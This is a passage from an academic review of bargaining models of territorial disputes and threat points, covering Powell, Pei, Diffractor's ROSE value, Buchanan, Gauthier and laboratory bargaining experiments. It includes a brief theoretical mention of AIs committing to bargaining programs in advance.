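Leventoğlu and Tarar changed the rules so that either side can attack in any round. If both sides are patient, the strong side can then get anything from $p - a$ to $p + b$ in some equilibrium. In the example, that is anything from 93 units to all 100. Leventoğlu and Tarar think that patient sides are most likely to reach a deal near the top of this range when the strong side proposes first. They suggest that if the sides are also unsure of each other's costs, a division in proportion to military strength, here 95 to 5, would be a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to single it out.

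This concerns only the 7 units that a dissatisfied strong side might leave to its neighbour. When neither side is dissatisfied, the line still stays where it is under the changed rules.

### When the line survives

The line holds if the strong side expects no more from a war than it already has, which means

$$q \ge p - a, \quad\text{or}\quad a \ge p - q.$$

The strong side's cost of conflict must be at least as large as the gap between its chance of winning and its present share. In the example, the gap is 95 − 60 = 35 units and the strong side's cost is only 2, so the condition fails. The weak side's cost of fighting doesn't affect the condition, whether it is 10 units or 50.

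A cost below 35 still helps the weak side. At a cost of 20, the strong side expects 75 units from a war, so the weak side keeps 25. Each extra unit of cost lets the weak side keep one more unit until the cost reaches 35, after which further increases make no difference. The line would also survive if the strong side's chance of winning were at most 62 per cent, or if the strong side already held 93 units.

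Powell subtracts the cost of fighting in every round after the war, so a cost of 35 units in this condition is a permanent loss of 35 per cent of everything in dispute. To equal that loss at $\delta = 0.9$, a one-time cost to the strong side would have to be 350 units, which is what the whole territory yields in three and a half rounds. At $\delta = 0.99$ it would have to be 3,500 units, so temporary damage does little to deter a very patient opponent.

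Under this condition, the weak side also gains more by threatening damage. Nash's rule raised its settlement only to 11 when it made a binding promise to destroy 30 units of the strong side's winnings. Here the same promise raises the strong side's cost from 2 to 32, so the strong side expects 63 units from a war and the weak side keeps 37. A promise to destroy 33 units would let the weak side keep all 40.

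In these models, a law, a treaty or a sense of fairness could protect the line only by raising the strong side's costs or lowering its odds of winning.

### When the costs are private

Powell is mainly interested in what happens when each side is unsure how much the other minds fighting. We again assume that there is no joint gain.

Suppose the weak side offers the strong side a share $x$. The strong side attacks if $p - a > x$ and otherwise accepts. It never responds with a larger demand, because the weak side will never offer more than it takes to satisfy the toughest opponent it might be facing. If the toughest opponent made a counter-demand, it would keep only its old holdings for another round and then get, at best, what it could have had by attacking at once, so it attacks immediately. A strong side that keeps talking therefore reveals that it is not willing to fight, and the weak side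 has no reason to offer it anything.

To get numbers, Powell assumes that each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the value of the whole territory. An offer of $x$ then leads to war with probability $p - x$, and the weak side's average payoff is

$$(p - x)(1 - p - b) + (1 - p + x)(1 - x).$$

This is largest at $x = p - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)$. In the example, where $b$ is 0.1, that is an offer of 50 units. The strong side already has 60, so the weak side does best to offer nothing. It accepts a 35 per cent risk of attack and gets 24.25 units on average, compared with the 7 it would have if it knew the strong side's cost. But if that cost really is 2 units, the strong side attacks.

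The weak side holds out because it thinks war might be very costly to the strong side. If it instead believed that the strong side's cost was between 0 and 4 units, it would do best to offer 95, and there would be no war. So a mistaken belief about the strong side's costs can keep the line in place for a while, but it leads to a war the weak side will almost certainly lose.

An outside observer who knows neither side's cost would average over the weak side's costs as well. The probability of war is then

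$$\Pi = |p - q| - |p - q|^2$$

as long as the gap between $p$ and $q$ is at most one half, and 1/4 for any larger gap. In the example the gap is 0.35, so the probability is about 23 per cent. The limit of 1/4 follows from the assumed range of costs, and other assumptions would give a different limit.

Leventoğlu and Tarar found that this risk also depends on when each side can attack. Under their rules, a patient strong side that receives a poor offer may refuse it and ask for more, and the weak side then agrees. Equilibria with a risk of war still exist, but Leventoğlu and Tarar consider the peaceful ones more plausible when the strong side is patient. They cite the Agadir Crisis of 1911, in which Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded the whole of the French Congo. Germany accepted considerably less after several rounds of offers, and there was no war. If they are right, uncertainty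 about costs leads to war mainly when something else makes the dissatisfied side impatient, such as a leader who expects to lose office soon.

### Power, holdings and the risk of war

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distribution of power keeps the peace. Balance-of-power writers say an even distribution does, because it restrains both sides. Preponderance-of-power writers say a lopsided one does, because the strong side gets its way without fighting and the weak side would be foolish to resist.

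In Powell's model, war is least likely when holdings match power, that is, when $p = q$, so neither view is right in general. If one side holds 60 units, the probability of war is zero when that side's chance of winning is 60 per cent, about 9 per cent when the two sides are evenly matched, and about 23 per cent when its chance of winning is 95 per cent. If it holds 95 units and has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the probability of war is zero. The model agrees with the balance-of-power school only when the two sides also have equal holdings.

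As the strong side gets stronger, the weak side becomes readier to accept any given demand, which favours peace. But the strong side also demands more, which makes war likelier. Each school has noticed one of these effects. When what each side holds matches its power, neither has anything worth fighting for, however strong or weak it is.

This result doesn't depend much on the numbers. Powell proves that the probability of war is zero whenever the gap between power and holdings is smaller than the lowest cost either side might have, provided neither side enjoys risk. A larger gap means a larger risk of war if the sides are neutral about risk, or if their positions are symmetric enough, but Powell gives a counterexample with risk-averse sides in very different positions.

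In an earlier model by Fearon, by contrast, the distribution of power had no effect on the probability of war. The results differ because the models have different fallbacks. In Fearon's model, the first side imposes a new division, which stands unless the other side goes to war to reverse it. The old division is already gone, so the gap between power and old holdings can't affect the probability of war.

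Statistical studies of real wars had also disagreed. Some found that an even distribution of power was more peaceful, some that a lopsided one was, and some found no relation. Powell suggests that they disagreed because researchers generally hadn't accounted for the existing division of benefits. His explanation is plausible but hard to check. Powell knew of one published measure of how satisfied states are with the status quo, and it amounts to assuming that every pair of states has split the benefits equally.

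Lawsuits are simpler because a plaintiff who sues for damages starts with none of the money, so the gap between power and holdings is just the plaintiff's chance of winning. Powell's model therefore implies that stronger cases are at least as likely to go to trial as weaker ones. George Priest and Benjamin Klein had earlier concluded that clear-cut cases were the least likely to go to trial.

### The predictions side by side

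The table applies the models to two sides that hold 60 and 40 units at the start. The strong side has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war, except in the three rows about land that makes its holder stronger. In those rows, its chance starts between 55 and 70 per cent and changes as the border moves.

| Model | Strong side | Weak side | Does the 60–40 line hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers, no force | 60 | 40 | Yes |
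| Alternating offers, no force, joint gain of 10 | 65 | 45 | Yes, and both sides gain |
| Alternating offers with force, strong side's cost 2 | 93 | 7 | No |
| Alternating offers with force, strong side's cost 35 or more | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Attack possible in any round, patient sides | 93 to 100 | 0 to 7 | No |
| Refusal means war, weak side makes the only offer | 93 | 7 | No |
| Refusal means war, Nash's rule | 99 | 1 | No |
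| Each side chooses its threat, Nash's rule | 99 | 1 | No |
| Refusal means war, strong side makes the only offer | 100 | 0 | No |
| Land adds a little to strength, strong side makes the demands | 70 | 30 | No |
| Odds of winning equal share of land, strong side makes the demands | 100 | 0 | No, it goes in 40 rounds |
| Land adds a lot to strength, strong side makes the demands | 100 | 0 | No, it goes in about nine rounds |

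When the strong side can use force at little cost, the choice between the two families of models makes little difference to the weak side. It gets between 0 and 7 units either way, if land doesn't affect the odds of winning. The choice matters far more when war is costly for the strong side. If the strong side's cost is 35 units instead of 2, the weak side keeps all 40 of its units when the fallback is the status quo. When the fallback is the fight, the threat payoffs are 60 for the strong side and −5 for the weak side, and Nash's rule gives the weak side only 17.5 units.

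Like most of the models in the table, Powell's model is also limited by its assumption that a settlement leaves the odds unchanged. A strong side that used its new land to improve its odds could later demand the remaining 7 units, as in Fearon's salami tactics.

### When each deal becomes the next status quo

In Powell's model a settlement ends the bargaining for good, but many real settlements only set the starting point for the next negotiation. Legislatures work this way when last year's budget stays in force until members agree on a new one. Anesi and Duggan (2016) describe the usual model, in which someone proposes a policy in each of infinitely many periods. If the others vote it down, the existing policy stays in place until the next period.

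When the fallback is the result of earlier bargaining, these models allow almost any outcome. Binmore and Eguia review the results for legislatures that divide a fixed budget by majority vote. In one equilibrium, whoever makes the proposal in a given period takes the entire budget. In others, a large majority or all the members share it equally. A later theorem showed that nearly any division can persist, so long as it gives something to at least a majority of members. Binmore and Eguia conclude that the theory has lost its power to predict.

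The status quo protects a member much less in these models than in a negotiation between two sides, because a majority can take away a member's share without that member's consent. A member keeps last period's share only if nobody organises a majority against it. If two sides both had to agree and there was no joint gain, the old division would continue.

Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) studies two players who, in each period, divide one unit of something that can't be stored. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half, which can change the division without the other's consent. Pei's example is a union leader who has repeatedly promised to resign unless wages rise by 50 per cent, and who could then hardly accept much less.

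If one player commits and the other stays flexible, the committed player gets what it demanded, and that division becomes the new status quo. If both stay flexible, they divide the unit according to the status quo. If both commit to half, each gets half. If their demands add up to more than one unit, both get nothing for that period, and the status quo stays the same.

Pei proves that when each division sets the next status quo, there are equilibria in which both players commit to half in almost every period, provided that the players are patient, the direct loss from committing is small, and both have some share at the start. If the status quo instead changed independently of the players' actions, neither would ever commit to less than the whole unit. A moderate demand would set no useful precedent, and it would give a player less than some mixture of staying flexible and demanding everything.

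The difficulty in the proof is to explain why anyone would bear the cost of committing to half when the status quo already gives them half. The reason is that a player who stays flexible is exposed if the other demands everything, which in Pei's equilibrium happens just often enough to justify the cost. If utility is the square root of a player's share, a commitment costs 0.01, and $\delta$ is 0.99, then by Pei's equations each player commits to half about 97.6 per cent of the time, stays flexible about 2.4 per cent of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. Staying flexible saves 0.01 but brings a 1-in-7,000 chance of losing a future income worth about 70. These roughly cancel out, so the players are willing either to commit to half or to stay flexible.

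Players who commit to half lose the current period's share if the other demands everything, but they keep the precedent, so a clash does little harm to a patient player. Some earlier models reached an even division only by having players punish unfair demands in ways that wasted much of the surplus. Pei's equilibria waste very little of it under any status quo.

When the players start with 60 and 40, Pei's model has several equilibria. In one, they soon move to an even split and mostly stay there. In another, the player with 60 immediately demands everything, and the other gives way and gets almost nothing from then on. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each player expects of the other.

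Pei also assumes that a clash hurts both players equally and that neither can win it. In the 100-unit example, however, the strong side would win a clash 19 times out of 20 and lose only 2 units from clashing, so it would have little reason to settle for half.

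## Arguments for keeping threats out of the fallback

In the example with 100 units, a strong side that is 95 per cent sure of winning and loses little by fighting leaves its neighbour with at most 7 units, whichever family of models we use. Several writers want threats to count for little or nothing in the fallback. Some argue that a fallback cannot exist without protection, some that threats are wasteful, and some that coercion is an unjust starting point for bargaining.

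### Something has to protect the fallback

Critch argues that Nash's 1950 rule needs a disagreement point, one fixed pair of payoffs that the parties get if talks fail, but that in practice each party can often change what the other gets outside the talks, and can make this depend on how the talks went. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, the other party might have him arrested, whereas after an ordinary failure both would just go home. The person making the threat therefore has no single fallback payoff. A fixed fallback exists only if something keeps each party's position safe from the other. For many people that safe position is their home, and Critch thinks norms such as "mind your own business" simplify bargaining by giving everyone somewhere to walk away to.

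To find the fallback in a given case, Critch would look for protections that exist before the talks begin. The best is a physical barrier strong enough to keep the other party out. Where there is no such barrier, a social convention may protect the boundary instead. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which party each of them would be. If so, he suggests, they may already share a convention that they never discussed.

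The models with force already include barriers and conventions, as factors that raise the strong side's costs or lower its odds. The veil of ignorance offers an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's strength. Suppose each party has an even chance of turning out to be the strong side. If both respect the line, each expects 50 units. A war gives 93 or −5, an average of 44, so they would agree not to fight. But a peaceful settlement of 99 and 1 also averages 50, so parties who care only about the average would be indifferent between that and the old line. Parties who dislike risk would prefer the old line, though they would like an even split better still. The veil therefore gives a good reason to avoid war and extreme inequality, but not much reason to keep this particular line. The case for the line is stronger when moving it does damage in itself, as it does with skin. Even then, a party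 that now knows it is strong may see no reason to keep an agreement it would have made in ignorance.

In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that there could be a series of fallbacks. The parties first bargain within their existing boundaries. If that fails, the conflict escalates, and they bargain again from tighter and less comfortable boundaries, and so on. This would make the status quo the fallback early in a dispute and the fight the fallback later. Such a series helps the weak side only if the strong side loses a lot by escalating, because otherwise a strong side that expects 93 units at the last stage has no reason to accept 60 at the first.

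### Threats that hurt the threatener

When parties can pay each other in money, Nash's 1953 theory of chosen threats gives a division now known as the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Diffractor objects that this rule rewards people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. Suppose one party acquires a torture curse and doesn't care whether it uses it, but the other party would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid it. Under the CoCo value, the first party can demand 500 dollars for not using the curse.

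The CoCo value is the only rule that meets a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions, so any other rule must break at least one of them. Diffractor would drop the condition that a party never loses by gaining options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that this driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, we might pay a lot to escape a curse that its owner could not help casting, but be unwilling to pay an owner who could choose not to cast it.

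Diffractor's alternative requires the fallback to be an equilibrium, meaning that each party's fallback action is the best it can do for itself given the other's. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can coordinate through a shared random signal, partly because computers can find them quickly. The parties then split the gains over the fallback equally. The equilibrium requirement rules out threats that a party makes only to frighten the other, because the party would wish it had chosen a different fallback if the talks failed. The proposal is unfinished, since a game can have many such equilibria and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them or to extend the proposal to more than two parties.

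Suppose the strong side in the example cannot conquer anything, but can destroy 30 of the weak side's 40 units by losing 1 of its own 60. Carrying out this threat would leave the two sides with 59 and 10 units, a gap of 49, so the CoCo value gives the strong side half of (100 + 49), or 74.5 units. Under Diffractor's rule the threat has no effect, because the strong side would rather have 60 units than 59. The fallback and the settlement are both 60 and 40.

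This rule can be very sensitive to small changes. If the strong side gained 1 unit from the destruction instead of losing 1, the destruction would be its best action. The fallback would then be 61 and 10, and an equal split of the other 29 units would give the strong side 75.5. A change of 2 units in its payoff would move the settlement by 15.5.

The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", avoids this jump. Imagine that one party, picked at random, moves first. It chooses an action, then pays the other party just enough to respond in the way that is best for the two of them together, instead of the way that is best for itself. The most that party 1 can secure by doing this is

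$$S_1 = \max_{a_1}\Big[\max_{a_2}(u_1 + u_2) - \max_{a_2} u_2\Big],$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the parties' actions. $S_2$ is the same with the roles reversed. If $M$ is the most the two can get together, party 1's average over the two orders of play is

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + S_1 - S_2).$$

This is the formula for chosen threats with $S_1$ and $S_2$ in place of the threat payoffs. If party 1 destroys 30 of party 2's units whatever party 2 does, both terms inside the brackets fall by 30, so $S_1$ doesn't rise and party 1 gains nothing from the threat. If the destruction is worth 1 unit to party 1, party 2 pays it 1 unit to refrain.

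| Rule | Strong side can destroy 30 of the weak side's units, at a cost of 1 | Strong side can attack, as in the original example |
|---|---|---|
| Each side chooses its threat (CoCo value) | 74.5 and 25.5 | 99 and 1 |
| Each fallback action must be a best response | 60 and 40 | 99 and 1 |
| ROSE value | 60 and 40 | 93 and 7 |

Neither of the newer rules protects the old line from a real attack. Attacking would bring the strong side 93 units instead of 60, so it is part of the only equilibrium. The ROSE value leaves the weak side with 7 units instead of 1, because the weak side has to give up only what the strong side could get by attacking. Powell's model with alternating offers gave the same division. These rules exclude threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out, but a dominant party needs such threats less, since it can often threaten to take things it wants.

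The ROSE value is also less resistant to conditional threats. A party that moves first may be able to choose an action that leaves the other party no good response except giving way. This can raise the first party's share, but only by as much as it could gain for itself, however much harm it threatens.

A party may also be able to turn a bluff into a real threat. One reader commented on Diffractor's post that if the fallback has to be an equilibrium, parties have a reason to change their own preferences before they bargain. In the example, if the strong side learned to enjoy destruction, gaining 1 unit from it instead of losing 1, its settlement would rise by 15.5 units under the best-response rule.

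Advanced AIs might be able to bind themselves before talks begin. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two AIs can each commit in advance to a program that sets their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the disputed resource alone or starting a conflict. The commitments can include changes to an AI's own values. An AI could also protect itself by refusing to learn the other's commitment until it has made its own, so that the other gains nothing by committing early. But if both do this, they may lock in incompatible demands, and then each carries out whatever it had planned for a failure.

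Another suggestion in the comments on Diffractor's post was to define the fallback as what really happens when bargaining breaks down. This is hard to observe for parties who always reach agreement, so the commenter proposed using the results of bargains that did fail.

### The cost of preparing to fight

Threats are also expensive, because a side has to arm itself to make them. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares how much two sides would spend on weapons if they expected to settle peacefully under different rules of division. One rule can be better for both sides because it leads them to waste less on weapons, whereas in most bargaining theory a rule that is better for one side is worse for the other.

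In one model, two sides claim the same piece of land. Each also has some secure land of its own and a fixed amount of labour. Each decides how much of its labour to turn into "guns" and uses the rest, together with its land, to produce "butter". They cannot make binding agreements about guns. Once armed, they could fight, and the side with more guns would be more likely to win all the disputed land. They prefer to divide it, because extra land adds less and less to a side's output, so getting half for certain is worth more than an even chance of getting everything. The guns are never used, but they affect the division because they determine what each side could expect from a fight.

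Anbarci and his co-authors compared three rules. Under split-the-surplus, both sides gain equally over their war payoffs. Under equal sacrifice, both fall equally short of their ideal payoffs, where a side's ideal is the best deal the other would accept instead of fighting. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which lies between the two, gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for over its war payoff.

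If the two sides start with equal resources, they arm equally and divide the disputed land in half under every rule, so all the guns are wasted. They build the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, which leaves both best off. Under split-the-surplus, another gun directly increases a side's own claim, while both sides lose from the smaller surplus. Under equal sacrifice, another gun uses up labour and so lowers the side's own ideal payoff, and it helps only indirectly, by reducing what the other side can hope for. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real effects even when everybody is armed, and that diplomats who denounce threats may be helping to keep such a norm alive.

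Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added trade, which a war would prevent. In their model, if two countries have 100 units of resources each and expect to fight, each spends 50 on guns and can then expect to win 50 of the 100 units that remain. A peaceful settlement is always better than this. If the gains from trade are large, equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can lead both countries not to arm, while Nash's rule always leads to some arming. If the gains are small, both countries arm under all three rules, and equal sacrifice is again best for both.

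These rankings hold for two equal sides. Anbarci and colleagues studied unequal sides only numerically. They found that equal sacrifice remains best for both sides unless they differ substantially, and that if they differ enough, there may be no rule that both prefer.

In the example with 100 units, equal sacrifice wouldn't help the weak side much. The strong side's ideal is 100 units and the weak side's is 7, so equal sacrifice gives them 96.5 and 3.5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 97.4 and 2.6, and split-the-surplus gives 99 and 1. All three depend on what each side would get from a fight, directly or through the ideal payoffs. A norm that ignored the fight and kept the existing division could save more on weapons, but it would have to save the strong side more than 33 units to leave that side better off than a war would. Equal rivals can both gain from a norm against threats, but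 it is much harder to see why a dominant party would adopt one.

### Coercion and the starting point in political philosophy

Social contract theorists who treat a society's laws and property rights as the result of a bargain must also say what people would have without one. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) answers that they would have whatever they could get and hold in anarchy.

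Buchanan, an economist, imagines two people who share an island without any law. If neither stole, one might get more bananas than the other with less effort. This wouldn't last, because each could do better by raiding the other's stores. They end up dividing their effort between producing, stealing and guarding so that neither would gain by changing their own mix. Buchanan calls what each then has the natural distribution. Both would gain by agreeing to steal and guard less, and he sees this disarmament agreement as the origin of law.

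John Locke and others started instead from what each person produces. Buchanan thinks people might well settle on this rule if both do better under it than under anarchy, because it is simple and well known. But a strong person may do better by stealing than by living on their own work, and would then refuse. If the difference in strength is extreme, the strong person might make the other work and take nearly everything. The disarmament agreement could then look like a slave contract, in which the weak person works for the strong one in return for slightly more than bare subsistence.

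In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the next chapter, Buchanan considers what happens to the agreement later. Suppose that A would have ten units in anarchy and B two. They disarm, each gains five, and they settle at 15 and 7. Years later A comes to think that anarchy would now give them six each. The old division still stands, but B has more to gain from overturning it, so A may agree to move to 13 and 9 in return for greater security. (If they bargained afresh and again split the gain of ten equally, each would get 11, so A keeps part of the old advantage.)

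In a large society, the pressure on A comes mainly through the state, which may become reluctant to enforce rights that differ greatly from what people could hold without it. Buchanan thinks that inherited land and wealth are more exposed to this pressure than skills are, because they may have nothing to do with their owner's abilities. He suggests that this partly explains why the children of rich families can seem so interested in justice.

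Buchanan insists that any change has to start from the existing rules, because no others exist. But in his account, the likely result of renewed anarchy determines which way the rules will drift. In the example with 100 units, the weak side holds 40 and would do very badly in a fight, so Buchanan's reasoning suggests that it would offer concessions for security. Two states also have no common government to enforce the old line while they negotiate.

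Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, argues that Buchanan's approach leads to illiberal conclusions. Buchanan meant to explain institutions like slavery, not to defend them. But he also held that reforms need the consent of everyone whose rights they change, which seems to imply that abolition would require the slave owners' agreement, and in practice probably compensation for them. Meadowcroft would add a right of exit, so that an agreement counts as consensual only if people are free to leave it. This would protect a slave who had somewhere to go, but it would do less for a people who want to stay on their own land, since leaving would mean giving up the land in dispute.

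John Rawls rejected bargaining strength as a basis for justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He criticized an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which a pianist and a trumpeter live close enough to disturb each other and must divide the evenings for playing between them. The trumpeter would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while the pianist would prefer silence to the noise. This gives the trumpeter a threat advantage, and Braithwaite's solution gives him well over half the evenings. Rawls replied that people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling things by force and cunning, so "to each according to his threat advantage" cannot be such a principle. In his own theory, people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, so strength gives them no advantage. His objection is a reason to reject threat points as a standard for what people ought to get,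 but it does not show that they poorly predict what people will get, which is what Buchanan mainly wanted to explain.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to keep threats out of the starting point while still appealing to each person's self-interest. He rejected both Buchanan's anarchy and the economist John Harsanyi's threat point as baselines. His own baseline excludes any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso and adapted it from Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. A person makes others worse off if they would have done better in that person's absence, so this is close to a no-interaction baseline. People then bargain only over what cooperation adds.

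Gauthier's starting point can also differ from the status quo. If both sides in the example acquired their units peacefully, the starting point is 60 and 40. But if the strong side had seized 20 of its 60 units from its neighbour, the starting point would be 40 and 60, and the boundary would have to move in the weak side's favour.

It is hard to explain why a strong party would accept a fallback that excludes threats. Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and depends on things like ideology, historical privilege or better technology. In Buchanan's slave contract, for example, the master wants to save the cost of guards, but once the guards have gone, the slave has little reason to keep working. A bargain that starts from coercion may therefore need continued coercion to last.

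Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, points out that Gauthier's agreement rests on rights people already have, whereas Buchanan's people create their rights by agreeing on them. Gauthier's agreement therefore cannot justify those rights. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory a partial theory of distributive justice because it covers only the gains from joint efforts. It offers little to someone who cannot contribute to those gains.

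The most serious problem for a weak party is that people have a reason to accept the proviso only if they expect to benefit from cooperating. Suppose that in the example willing cooperation would add $G$ units that a conqueror could not obtain by force, and that the two sides would share them equally. The strong side would then have $60 + G/2$ units, compared with 93 from a war, so it would prefer to cooperate only if $G$ were more than 66, an amount larger than everything it already holds.

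## Experiments with people and with language models

Bargaining models usually assume that both sides know their fallback and make full use of it. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter sets what each player gets without a deal, and so knows which settlement the theory predicts. Because most of these experiments fix the fallback by rule, they are good evidence of how strongly a fallback affects a deal, but weaker evidence of which fallback people would choose if they could either keep what they have or fight.

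### How far a better fallback moves the deal

Under Nash's rule, a player gains half a unit for each unit added to their own fallback or taken from the other player's. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) add the sizes of these two effects, so a total of 1 means that people respond as fully as the theory predicts. All the well-known bargaining solutions give a total of 1 when two risk-neutral players divide a fixed sum. Risk aversion doesn't explain a lower total, since the standard ways of modelling it still give 1 or more.

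In an experiment published in 2013, the same two economists gave each player a random fallback worth between 5 and 45 per cent of the money. Some pairs played a Nash demand game, in which both players name a demand simultaneously and get only their fallbacks if the demands add up to more than the total. Other pairs bargained freely, making offers back and forth until time ran out. An extra 10 units of fallback brought a player about 2 units in the demand game and about 3 in free bargaining, while the theory predicts 5.

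Players might ignore a fallback that they got by luck, so in the later experiment they had to earn it. At the University of Aberdeen, 176 people spent five minutes per round turning strings of letters into numbers, and every string they finished added 15 pence to their fallback. They then bargained in pairs over £10. One player in each pair had shorter strings, without being told so, and usually ended up with the better fallback. In about a quarter of pairs, this player's fallback was more than £5, so they would have earned less from an equal split than from no deal.

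The table gives the total response among pairs that reached a deal.

| | Neither fallback above half the money | One fallback above half the money |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Two minutes of free offers | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Only 0.87 is statistically compatible with the predicted value of 1. Averaged over all pairs that bargained freely, the better fallback was worth 43 per cent of the money and the worse one 26 per cent, which should lead to a split of about 59 to 41. The pairs that agreed settled on 56 to 44.

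Equal splits account for much of the shortfall. When neither fallback was above half, 54 per cent of the deals in the demand game and 42 per cent of those in free bargaining were equal splits. When one fallback was above half, these figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. An equal split is easy to find and looks fair, and both players gain from it as long as neither could get more than half by walking away. It matters more in the demand game, where players can't exchange offers and each has to guess what the other will ask for. Only 62 per cent of pairs reached a deal in that game, against 80 per cent in free bargaining.

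Other experiments suggest that people are drawn to an equal split. Anbarci and Feltovich describe one in which a player chose which of two divisions to propose, and the other player could accept or refuse. People refused a demand for 80 per cent of the money much more often when the proposer could have offered an equal split than when the only alternative was to demand everything.

The size of the response varies a lot between studies. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied several sources of bargaining strength, including patience and outside options, and found between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted response. Fischer and colleagues (2007) had each player name both an ambitious demand and a more modest one, and found about three-quarters of the predicted response.

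These experiments are reasonably good evidence that the fallback matters, and that people respond to it less than bargaining models predict. That does little to help a very weak side, because Anbarci and Feltovich found that the equal split loses most of its appeal when one side's fallback is above half. In the example with 100 units, the strong side's fallback is above half whether it keeps its 60 units or expects 93 from a war.

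### Earned positions and claims that can no longer be met

People sometimes accept less than their fallback. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, one player could typically take about 80 per cent of the money and leave the other with little or nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally. The players bargained face to face and both had to sign a record of their agreement, so the favoured player couldn't take the larger share anonymously.

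In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer tested whether people use a strong position more fully if they think they deserve it. Some players won the better position in a game of skill, while others got it at random. Winning the position made little difference by itself. Players used their position substantially more only when they had won it and the instructions also made clear that using it was acceptable. Even then, the favoured players received less on average than they could have got by walking away.

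Later experiments have found that earning a position has small effects. In a 2017 study by Feltovich, people responded slightly more to a fallback they had earned than to one they got at random. Schurter and Wilson studied a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much to give the other. Players gave less when they got that role through a quiz than through a die roll, and less still when they got it for having completed more university courses.

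A boundary can also be a claim that one side can no longer enforce. Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, tested whether such claims still influence a deal. Players earned claims to a sum of money through their performance in a quiz, but the sum then shrank and could no longer cover both claims. The claims no longer gave anyone a right to the money, but they still affected opening offers, concessions and final agreements.

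This is some evidence that an existing division matters in itself, beyond the cost of overturning it. Models such as Powell's leave out this effect, unless we count a player's reluctance to ignore a claim as a cost of fighting. But the result comes from people who understand what it means to earn something and expect others to understand it too. The sums were also small, so players gave up little by respecting the other's claim. A strong side that stood to gain 33 units out of 100 by ignoring an old line would have a much better reason to ignore it, and it might not share the norm.

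### When refusing a deal means a fight

In the experiments above, players who failed to agree received their fallbacks. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, made them fight instead. In the main experiment, 288 students in Munich bargained over 549 points, worth about 11 euros. Each played 30 rounds, with a partner and role drawn at random each time.

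If two players failed to agree, both bought "effort", and each one's chance of winning all the points was their share of the total effort. The strong player paid less per unit. Let $c_S$ and $c_W$ be the prices that the strong and weak players pay, $p_S$ and $p_W$ their chances of winning, and $V$ the prize. If each player buys the amount that is best given what the other buys, then

$$p_S = \frac{c_W}{c_S + c_W},$$

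and both players spend the same total, $p_S p_W V$. A fight is therefore worth $p_S V - p_S p_W V = p_S^2 V$ to the strong player, and $p_W^2 V$ to the weak one.

In the very unequal version the prices were 2 and 7. The strong player should win 78 per cent of the time, and a fight is worth about 60 per cent of the prize to the strong player and 5 per cent to the weak one. The other 35 per cent is wasted. With this fight as the threat point, Nash's rule gives each player a share equal to their chance of winning, 78 per cent for the strong player and 22 per cent for the weak one. In the nearly equal version, with prices of 4 and 5, the same rule gives a split of 56 to 44.

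The computer proposed to half of the players that they divide the points by Nash's rule, and each player could accept or reject the proposal. The other half played a Nash demand game. Some further players also played the demand game, but were shown the division under Nash's rule as a suggestion they could ignore. The table shows how often each arrangement ended in a fight.

| | Nearly equal strength | Very unequal strength |
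|---|---|---|
| Computer proposes a division that follows strength | 34% | 36% |
| Each player names a demand | 27% | 53% |
| Each player names a demand after seeing a suggested division | 32% | 51% |

#### When the computer proposes the division

When the proposal followed the players' strength, inequality between them had almost no effect on how often they fought. This fits Powell's prediction that the risk of war depends on the gap between power and benefits, not on power alone. But about a third of the pairs fought, although no pair should fight if both sides know all the costs and care only about money.

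Most of these fights began because the weak player rejected the proposal. In the very unequal version, weak players did so 33 per cent of the time and strong players 9 per cent. A weak player who rejected gave up 22 per cent of the prize for a fight worth about 5 per cent in theory. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people care about finishing ahead of the other player, and only a fight gives the weak player a chance of that. They compare this to the "desperado effect" in evolutionary biology, where an animal that always gives in to stronger rivals always ends up behind them. The weak players may also have needed time to learn how badly fights would go, since their rejection rate fell to about 20 per cent in later rounds.

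Herbst and colleagues then tried proposals that did not match the players' strength. They offered very unequal players a 56 to 44 division, although the strong player could expect about 60 per cent from a fight. This leaves the strong player dissatisfied in much the same sense as in Powell's model, so that player should reject the proposal. Strong players rejected it 45 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent when the proposal matched strength, but more than half the time they accepted less than they could have expected from fighting.

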